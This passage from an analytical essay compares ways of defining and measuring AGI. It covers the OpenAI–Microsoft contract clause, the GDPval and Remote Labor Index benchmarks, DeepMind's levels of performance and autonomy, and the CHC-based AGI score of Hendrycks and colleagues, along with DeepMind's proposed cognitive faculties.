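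The announcement does not define AGI or name the panel members. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that outsiders could not tell how the panel would work or which definition it would apply. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). So a definition was still in force, but the companies did not reveal whether it included the $100 billion.

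Two months later, they amended the agreement again. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April differ from the October ones mainly in what depends on AGI:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
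| Cloud hosting for developers' access to OpenAI's models | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Any cloud provider, though products normally reach Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

Transformer puts the payments at a reported 20% or so of OpenAI's revenue, so under the October terms a positive verdict from the panel would have saved OpenAI a large and growing sum. Microsoft had gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, the October agreement subjected its models to limits based on computing power, which is easier to measure than whether a system outperforms people at most work.

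Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. This is their inference, since the companies' April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) mostly describes the change as a loosening of commercial ties, with Microsoft giving up its exclusive right to sell access to the models.

The inference holds for the payments, which now end on a fixed date, and for exclusivity, which Microsoft no longer has. It is less certain for the research methods, because the April announcement doesn't cover them and the October rule might still apply. Even so, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, what it owed Microsoft did not depend on whether anyone called the model AGI.

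By then OpenAI's leaders had lost some of their enthusiasm for the term AGI. In August 2025, Altman called it "not a super useful term", as The Decoder pointed out when the October agreement gave it a large role. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, preferred to aim for an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to define that when the time came. In April 2026, Altman published new principles. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes them as dealing less with a future AGI and more with the present, though OpenAI still writes in them of working with "other AGI efforts".

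### Measuring paid work

A panel trying to apply the charter's definition would have needed evidence about how well AI systems work. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 offer some, though their results seem at first to contradict each other.

OpenAI built GDPval, named after gross domestic product. Tejal Patwardhan and her colleagues chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They included only occupations in which people work mostly on a computer, such as law, nursing and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours. It comes with reference files and calls for a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

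Another professional from the same occupation then compares the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the first results, on a subset of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% and GPT-5 scored roughly 40%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos and small computer games. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable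 client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

The best agent, Manus, managed this for 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 for 1.7%. Many deliverables were incomplete or of poor quality, and some files would not open. In one kind of failure, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The agents did better at editing sound, making images and writing reports. These results date from October 2025, and developers have since replaced the agents several times, so the 2.5% figure may no longer be accurate.

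The same model, GPT-5, scored 40% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index within weeks of each other. Part of the gap comes from the tests' different scales. A model as good as the experts would score about 50% on GDPval, or somewhat more with draws, because it would win as often as it lost. On the Remote Labor Index, a worker as good as the freelancers would score close to 100%. GPT-5 was therefore not far below parity on GDPval but very far below it on the Remote Labor Index.

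The size of a project also matters. A client who orders a product video needs the script, pictures, sound and editing all to be usable. An agent that gets each of five such components right half the time would look respectable on any single component, but if its mistakes are independent, it completes the whole project only about 3% of the time.

The tests also sample different work. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The freelance projects are weighted towards design and multimedia, which require an agent to operate specialised software and inspect its own output. Mazeika's group did not set out to represent the whole economy, and a sample with more writing would probably have produced higher scores.

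The Remote Labor Index is a better test than GDPval of the charter's phrase "highly autonomous", because an agent has to take a project from the brief to something a client would pay for. GDPval is a better guide to "most economically valuable work", because it covers occupations chosen for their contribution to the economy. Neither benchmark covers physical jobs, and a score of 83% on GDPval doesn't mean that a system can do 83% of the work in an economy.

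OpenAI also found that models finished GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but this counts only running time and the price of using the model. An employer would also have to pay someone to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. To catch these, a reviewer has to read everything carefully, which removes much of the saving.

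### Jobs and prices

Even perfect scores on both tests would not show that a system could hold a job. Each GDPval task comes with its instructions and files already prepared, and the model makes one attempt. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers gave it less context. In most offices, part of the job is working out what the boss or client wants and noticing when they have asked for the wrong thing. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require conversation with the client, so it doesn't test these skills either.

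People also do not lose a share of their job in proportion to the tasks a machine takes over. If a model drafts all of an accountant's reports, the accountant may take on more clients and spend the day talking to them. The remaining tasks may then limit how much the firm can do, and the firm may pay more for them.

Prices cause a separate difficulty. Return to the 60 carers and 40 accountants. Before automation, accounting makes up 64% of the wages. Suppose that the system then does the same amount of accounting for one-sixteenth of the price, so that work worth $3.2 million now costs $200,000. The carers still earn $1.8 million. Accounting has fallen to 10% of the total, and a system that outperformed humans at "most economically valuable work" no longer does, although it has become no worse. (Customers might buy much more accounting at the lower price, which would soften the effect.)

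Anyone applying the definition can avoid this by fixing a date, for instance by asking whether a system could do most of the work that people were paid for in 2018. Economists similarly use a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation. However, a measure with a fixed date gradually becomes outdated as the economy changes. OpenAI gave no date, so a system could approach the threshold and then move further from it as it succeeded.

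Work is still a reasonable thing to define AGI by. Most people who ask about AGI want to know whether it will take their job or make them richer, and a record score on grid puzzles is little help in answering either question. Gubrud, too, defined AGI by work because he was worried about its consequences. Bad work is also less likely to get past a paying client than past a benchmark, because the client has to use the result.

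Defenders of the charter can also accept most of the objections and refine its definition by choosing a base year, measuring complete jobs and counting the cost of supervision. Such a definition would be quite informative about whether employers could replace people, and some writers now prefer to give that outcome its own name, such as "replacement AI".

It would still not measure how general a system is. Developers could reach the threshold by adding skill in one occupation at a time, which Chollet called "buying" skill. The model might then be unable to learn a new occupation, but that would not matter to an employer hiring only for the old ones.

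## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

OpenAI's definition has one threshold, so a system either qualifies as AGI or doesn't. In November 2023, *Levels of AGI*, a paper by eight researchers at Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposed a scale instead. The scale is modelled on the levels of driving automation, which let regulators and carmakers discuss partly self-driving cars without arguing over whether a car really drives itself. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier, was a co-author.

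### Six principles

The researchers went through nine earlier ideas of AGI, including Gubrud's, OpenAI's and the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its written replies from a human's. They drew six principles from the comparison:

- Judge a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism. It does not have to think like a person or be conscious.
- Measure performance as well as generality. A model that attempts both programming and mathematics has range, but that is not enough if its answers are unreliable.
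- Count cognitive tasks and leave out physical ones. The cognitive tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- Ask what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. A company might keep a capable system off the market for legal or safety reasons.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life, including ones that are hard to score automatically.
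- Describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

The third principle gives learning a smaller role than Chollet does. Morris and colleagues cite him and call the ability to learn new skills essential, because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. But they treat learning as one ability among several and score it by comparing the system's performance with people's. Chollet's ratio also accounts for how much knowledge and practice the system needed.

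### Levels of performance

The scale is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. These are the levels, with some of the authors' examples from the January 2024 revision:

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
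| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
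| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Not yet achieved; this would be superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested. Testers rating a system's written English, for example, would compare it only with that of adults who can read and write English. The 50th percentile is therefore the level of the median person with that skill, which can be far above that of a typical person.

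Unlike the higher levels, the lowest AI level, "Emerging", is defined by comparison with unskilled people, so it covers a very wide range of ability. A general system slightly worse than the median lawyer, programmer and translator would still be "Emerging", the same level as the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

"Levels of AGI" says that most earlier definitions of AGI correspond roughly to "Competent AGI", and that reaching this level might bring rapid social change. It matches OpenAI's charter to "Virtuoso AGI", two levels higher. That is a demanding reading of "outperform humans", since the charter doesn't mention the top 1% of workers.

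*Levels of AGI* rated the leading language models "Emerging" as of September 2023, but it also listed them in the narrow column as "Competent" for short essays and simple programming. A September 2025 revision renamed level 4 "Exceptional", the name Lassiter and Bent use in their survey. It also changed the paper's title to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* to satisfy a conference rule. The revision note mentions no new ratings.

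*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, repeats DeepMind's rating of frontier language models as "Emerging". But the models DeepMind rated are about three years old, so the rating is not evidence about current ones.

### A separate scale for autonomy

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, because people decide how much independence to give a system. A more capable system can be given more independence, but its owners may not want to give it. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner or a driving examiner may need a car that a person drives.

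Their autonomy scale also has six levels. At level 0, a person does everything. AI is then successively a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an "expert" that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and finally a fully autonomous agent. A grammar checker is a tool, and a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. (An "expert" on this scale need not be "Expert" on the performance scale.)

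The scales are related, however. "Levels of AGI" predicted that a system would work well as a collaborator, expert or agent only if it could judge when to ask a person for help, and that full autonomy would probably require "Virtuoso AGI" or superintelligence. Companies began selling agents long before anyone had shown that a system had reached that level, but the agents' very low early scores on the Remote Labor Index were consistent with the forecast.

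Separating the scales makes it possible to describe a very capable system that only gives advice. It is unclear whether such a system would be AGI under OpenAI's wording.

### Most tasks or the weakest tasks

A general system needs one overall level, although it will do better at some tasks than at others. Morris and colleagues say that each level specifies the "minimum performance over most tasks". When they discuss testing, they expect the required share of tasks to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, which is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "most" as more than half. They mention 90% as a possible rule but decline to adopt it.

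"Levels of AGI" also says that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Read literally, this would let a few failures disqualify a system that succeeds at hundreds of other tasks.

These standards can give very different results. Suppose a system is tested on ten equally weighted groups of tasks. Compared with skilled adults, it scores between the 90th and 99th percentiles on six groups, at the 60th on two and at the 10th on two.

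A formula from Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, can express the choice. In simplified notation, it is

$$G_{\delta} = \sup\{\theta : P(\text{score} \geq \theta) \geq 1-\delta\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of tasks on which the system may fall short, and $G_{\delta}$ is the highest score that it reaches on all the rest. If the scores are percentiles, the hypothetical system gets these results:

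| Share of tasks that must reach the level | Percentile that the system reaches on that share | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Above the 90th | Expert |
| 80% | 60th | Competent |
| 90% | 10th | Emerging |
| 100%, the capability floor | 10th | Emerging |

If a level means performance on most tasks, the system is "Expert", because six of the ten groups are a majority. If a level means the capability floor, the system is only "Emerging", assuming that even the weaker practitioners are at least as good as unskilled people. It would also be "Emerging" under a 90% rule. The system's abilities are the same in every row, so the two-level difference comes entirely from the share of tasks required.

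*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), a later paper by Morris, Dan Altman (of DeepMind, not OpenAI's Sam Altman) and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, proposes an index of how uneven a model's abilities are. It states that the floor of a system's general capability "determines" its level of progress towards AGI, and cites the levels paper for this. The conclusion calls this view a refinement of how people understand AGI, which is more accurate, because the 2023 wording did not settle whether the floor determines the level. The researchers add that these are their own opinions, not official DeepMind policy.

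The argument for the floor is that real work combines abilities. A system that excels at mathematics but has almost no memory could solve each problem in a research project and still lose track of the project. The jaggedness paper similarly suggests that a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much impact, however good its mathematical reasoning is. An average score or a count of tasks passed would hide that weakness.

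Most people would fail a test that required them to be above the median on every ability. If ten abilities were unrelated to one another, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Real abilities tend to go together, so the actual share would be higher, but still a minority. If the standard were the median *practitioner* in ten different professions, hardly anyone would pass. In 2023, Morris and colleagues gave this kind of reason for not requiring AGI to meet the standard on every task, noting that individual people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven.

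The floor is therefore a sensible standard only for a short list of abilities that other work depends on, which would include memory but not writing limericks. Using it this way means deciding which abilities count rather than how many tasks a system must pass. The 2026 paper offers several possible lists without choosing one.

A floor is also a poor guide to a system's effects. Morris and colleagues' 2026 paper warns that a system with a modest floor and very high peaks might transform particular industries long before any system reached a high floor across all skills. A government that tracked only the level could miss this. The paper does not assign a level to any current model, so readers cannot see how the floor would be applied in practice.

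### Between narrow and general

The grid has five levels of AI performance but only two of generality. A system that could do all the work of a law firm and nothing else would be hard to place, because law is much broader than chess or protein folding but is a small part of what people can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile AI agents by their autonomy, their efficacy (roughly, how much they can affect their surroundings), the complexity of their goals and their generality, which has five grades. Their examples include AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car and Claude 3.5 with tools. Such a profile suits a regulator better than the label "narrow", which applies to both a Go program and a self-driving car, although only the car can hit someone.

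*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) proposes adding a "Broad" column to the grid, between "Narrow" and "General", for systems that excel in some areas and have more modest general abilities. It presents such systems as a stage on the way from "Emerging" to "Expert" AGI.

The DeepMind researchers could reply that they never meant generality to be all or nothing. They refer to "levels of generality" and leave open what share of tasks each level requires. More columns would need more boundaries, and someone would have to decide how many areas of work make a system "broad". Only the boundary of the general column matters for deciding when AGI has arrived.

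That is a fair defence of two columns as a simplification, but it doesn't help to place the legal system. A better solution is to report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level. The hypothetical system above is "Expert" on 60% of task groups and at least "Competent" on 80%, so its generality can be shown without any columns. The scale would be harder to use, however, because a system would no longer have a single level.

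### Which people, tasks and tools

A percentile has no meaning until someone specifies the people and the tasks. Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" therefore fails as a definition. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks or agreed way to combine the results. He wants every claim about AGI to name its tasks, how often each kind occurs, the measure of performance, and the limits on the system's computing, memory, time and tools, and he considers a claim without these undefined rather than false.

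A system's rating can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose that 20 adults in a group of 1,000 can translate from Japanese. A system as good as the median translator beats half of them, so it is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and rates as "Competent". It also beats the 980 people who can't translate, which puts it at about the 99th percentile of the whole group.

Morris and colleagues seem to mix up these two comparisons. They rate DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Their definition requires it to be better than 90% of people who *can* draw, which is a much harder test.

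The choice of tasks is just as important. In the example with ten task groups, the testers could divide each of the eight stronger groups into three and leave the two weak ones whole. If the system scored the same on each subdivision as on the original group, it would now be at or above the 60th percentile on 24 of 26 groups, or 92%. Under a 90% rule, it would rise from "Emerging" to "Competent" only because the testers had regrouped the tasks.

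*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) offers the best proposal so far for which people to compare AI systems with. This DeepMind group, which includes Morris and Legg, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). The people and the AI system would get the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. The tests would cover basic mental abilities, such as attention and memory, so fewer people would be tested on skills they had never learned, such as translating a particular language.

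This answers much of Majumdar's objection. Anyone can define "human level" by choosing a sample of people and a set of tests. The choice is partly a convention, but it makes the claim testable, and others can repeat the test with a different sample. Majumdar also objects that humans are not truly general because they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks, but this has less force against a scale that only compares machines with people. Chollet likewise limits generality to the human range.

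However, the new baseline differs from the 2023 standard of "skilled adults", so a result at the 50th percentile of Burnell's sample would not show that a system was "Competent" on the original scale. The older framework also still has no fixed set of tasks. "Levels of AGI" called for a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, but did not include one.

How the tests should handle tools is also unsettled. The 2023 paper left open whether people should have tools during the tests, and suggested the answer might depend on the task. For example, it makes sense to compare a self-driving car's safety with that of a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The jaggedness paper instead compares a model by itself with people who have no help. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use the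 whole system and outsiders often can't separate the parts.

They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The effect can be large, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two totals on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A change of that size could move a system up a level without any change to the model inside it.

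## An AGI score built from human cognitive tests

DeepMind's 2023 scale set levels for AGI but had no fixed tasks for deciding which level a system had reached. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied a long list of tasks and a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

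The score covers only mental abilities. It leaves out physical skills, as DeepMind does, and the specialised knowledge that particular jobs require. It isn't meant to predict how much work AI will automate, so a high score would not show that a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who test it in people. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, and Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of their co-authors.

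CHC theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has turned) and paper folding. The vocabulary and knowledge results correlate at 0.7, as do the rotation and folding results, but every other pair correlates at only 0.3. The simplest explanation is that the tests draw on two abilities, one verbal and one spatial. Because even the weaker correlations are above zero, a psychologist might add a general ability that contributes to both.

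The theory arranges abilities in the same way. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing are below it, and each broad ability contains narrow ones such as spatial scanning. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly. Psychologists still dispute parts of it, even as a description of human intelligence.

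### Ten abilities, ten points each

The AGI score gives each of ten abilities the same weight. These are the results for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, with one example of a task for each ability:

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
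| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Say which pictures appeared in a set shown moments ago | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
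| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Several tasks come directly from psychology. Raven's Progressive Matrices show a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker must work out the rule and pick the pattern that completes the grid. On the visual version, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile of human scores, 1 point if it reaches the 50th, and 2 points if it reaches the 90th. A version described in words is worth another 2 points.

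One test covers theory of mind, the understanding of what other people know or believe. Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know this. Another test checks for hallucinations, which are confident false statements, by asking for the key strategy that Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. The system should point out that he never fought one.

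For school subjects, the score uses American AP examinations, which secondary-school students take for university credit. A system earns the 2 points in science if it gets the top mark in both chemistry and biology without simply having memorised the answers.

*A Definition of AGI* lists tasks and lets graders use the best tests available at the time, rather than providing a data set or an automatic test. This makes the list less likely to become outdated and harder for a company to train on. However, two graders may give the same model different scores, which the paper accepts.

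### Where the points went

The graded version of GPT-4 could not handle images or sound, which explains its zeros for vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from these two abilities. Most of the rest came from reasoning (7) and mathematics (6).

A system can score zero for an ability it partly has, because many of the pass marks are all or nothing. The single point for planning requires at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, so a system that scores 85% on both earns no more than one that guesses at random. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, despite a large improvement over the earlier GPT-4o. One requirement is a score above 80% on a benchmark called SPACE. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a subset of SPACE, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o and an average of 88.9% for people.

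GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. To earn them, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without internet search. A system can keep its rate low by declining to answer when it is unsure. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer.

Hendrycks and colleagues did the grading themselves, so the scores call for some caution. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes 58% for GPT-5, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. More importantly, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and there seems to be no published score for any 2026 model. The 57% therefore describes a model more than a year old, and it doesn't measure the current distance to AGI.

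Results on other tests can't fill the gap. Chollet's definition centers on learning to deal with something new, so GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 was a major advance by his standards. But Hendrycks and colleagues relate that kind of test to "adaptation", which is worth 1 point. Even with induction, which they relate to the older ARC puzzles, the total is only 5 points, a small part of the score.

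Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In an undated note added to his essay with Hiscott, he says newer models have made him more confident, but he gives no new score.

### Remembering after two days

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as taking in and keeping new information from recent experience, and they treat it as a test of continual learning.

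In one test, the grader introduces several fictional people, each with details such as a job and a hobby. After "48 hours' worth of experiences", the grader asks which of them is the botanist. In another, the grader teaches the system an invented cipher, names it, and two days later asks the system to encrypt a message with it. A user may also tell the system to use the Oxford comma, and a week later the grader checks whether it still does so without a reminder. Some tasks would be hard for people too, such as recalling at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words after two days while adding few words that were not in the set.

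Every test has to take place in a new session, with external tools switched off. A language model fails under these conditions because it is "read-only", in Voss's term, and keeps nothing when a conversation ends.

Some chat products get around this by saving notes about a user and showing them to the model in later conversations. The rules give internet search as an example of an external tool, but a notes feature may be part of the product, so graders could reasonably disagree about whether to allow it. Their decision would probably affect the score on the simpler tasks.

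Khoja and Hiscott regard this as the hardest gap to close. They expect ordinary engineering to fix GPT-5's other weaknesses, including its poor vision, but think continual learning needs a breakthrough, perhaps one about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja's forecast also depends heavily on closing this gap, because storage is worth 10 points and a system can't reach 95% without getting at least half of them.

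### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system relies on a strength to make up for a serious weakness. Their main example is the use of the context window, the amount of text or other material a model can take into account at once. A programmer can put all of a project's files into the window, and the model will then seem to know the project. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of earlier work.

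Someone who hears speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day hears about 290,000 words in two days. Some models can take in a million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750,000 words, so two days of speech would fit easily. A year of speech would be more than 50 million words, which would not fit. For speech, then, the 48-hour gap in the tests is too short to expose the weakness, and only the rule about starting a new session prevents a model with a long context window from passing.

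The other example is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database or the internet for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the window. It reduces hallucinations, but the authors argue that it hides two problems. The model still cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing memory of its own experiences. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on the paper, gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

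It is debatable whether a system that depends on such aids has the ability. Suppose an assistant writes a note after each conversation and reads its notes before the next. A client says in March that she is allergic to nuts, and in June the assistant leaves nuts off her menu. This should count as remembering by the standards of Burnell and colleagues, whose DeepMind framework tests a whole system with its built-in tools. They judge what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They point out that "long-term" and "short-term memory" are names for mechanisms in the human brain, which an AI system may not need. They care about how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. People also rely on brain systems with different functions, so a separate memory module is not strange.

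Hendrycks's group would presumably call the notes a contortion, but most of its objections to such aids are about how well they work. If an aid is slow, loses information or fails after several weeks, graders can detect that with a test that lasts several weeks, so they don't need to ban the aid.

A better reason to ban it is that notes preserve only what the system selected to record, and some learning is hard to write down at all. Someone who has spent a month learning to recognise birdsong can't pass on the skill in a notebook. The tests include tasks of this kind, such as naming a speaker from a voice the system heard two days earlier.

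Banning tools also makes the results easier to interpret. Burnell and colleagues concede that if a system can search the internet when asked about historical events, the test measures only its ability to search. They propose giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply the ban consistently. They turn search off for common-sense questions and hallucination tests but leave it on for current affairs, because a model trained months ago has no other source of recent news. This is sensible, since well-educated adults look up the news too, but it lets search stand in for learning in only part of the score.

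Under their definition, AGI depends on whether a system can match a person, and a person normally has a diary and a phone. Built-in aids should therefore count towards AGI, as long as the tests run long enough and cover skills as well as facts. Testing without the aids is more useful to a developer who wants to know what the system lacks.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published their own list of ten in March 2026. It draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as on psychology. Eight of the faculties are basic:

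- perception, which takes in information from the surroundings;
- generation, which produces text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The same task often belongs under different headings in the two frameworks:

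| Task | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts | General knowledge | Memory |
| Learning a procedure and keeping it | Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory |
| Planning a trip | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Working out what someone else knows | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition |
| Responding quickly | Speed | No faculty; measured separately |

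DeepMind's protocol has three stages. Researchers first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, vary their difficulty and format, and have an independent third party check both the tasks and the results. Next, they give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty and present the ten results as a capability profile, with no overall total.

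Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want further checks, because no sample includes everything people can do. They also want each result to include a measure of uncertainty, since a model can give very different answers to the same task.

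The protocol's main advantage is its human sample. Burnell's group criticises earlier proposals, including Hendrycks's, for lacking robust comparisons with people. The pass marks for the AGI score come from examinations, published benchmark results and the authors' own judgement, and nobody seems to have given the full set of tasks to a group of well-educated adults. Most of them would probably score below 100%. Someone exactly average on Raven's matrices would get only 2 of the 4 points for induction. Hardly anyone could get full marks for visual generation without equipment, because the tasks include producing short videos, for example of a grizzly bear catching a fish.

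One advantage of the AGI score is that it has been calculated for real systems. The DeepMind paper so far offers only three hypothetical profiles. Burnell's group found that good tests were scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and that many existing tests were public, so models might have seen the answers.

DeepMind therefore ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues invited people to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, and offered $200,000 in prizes. Entrants could try their tests on several leading models. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant's account, describes a benchmark for the executive functions track. DeepMind promised the results for 1 June, but a list of winners is hard to find, and it is unclear whether any entry has become part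 of a private test. The competition was for test designs, so it could not by itself produce a human baseline or a profile.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Both groups assume that categories of human ability are a useful way to divide up what machines can do. They started from overlapping research but arrived at different lists, and the choice of list affects the results. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, neither of which is a separate faculty in DeepMind's framework. Without those two categories, it would have 37 of the remaining 80 points, or 46% instead of 57%.

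The deeper difficulty is that CHC theory groups abilities by how test results correlate across people, and the correlations may differ across machines. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this need not hold for AI systems, which is partly why they weight the ten abilities equally.

The concession affects how test results can be interpreted, as well as the weights. When someone does well on a few tasks that measure an ability, a psychologist can expect them to do well on similar ones, because the theory defines the ability that way. A machine's success on a few tasks may reveal little about how it would do on the rest. The authors partly allow for this by warning that a system can solve all their examples and still lack the ability.

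GPT-5's results suggest that grouping abilities by type of input might suit it better. For GPT-5 and other leading models, the type of input seems to matter at least as much as the type of thinking. In working memory, GPT-5 got both points for text, neither of the 2 for sound, and 1 of the 4 for images. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when the patterns are described in words, and conclude that the main problem is seeing the puzzle.

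The same weakness can lower the total score several times. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed, 16 were for vision, hearing, and working memory for images and sounds. Another 7 were for speed, and several of the speed tests also require images, sound or a mouse. If these failures have a common cause, better perception could raise the scores for vision, hearing, working memory and speed together. "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that the ten abilities depend on one another.

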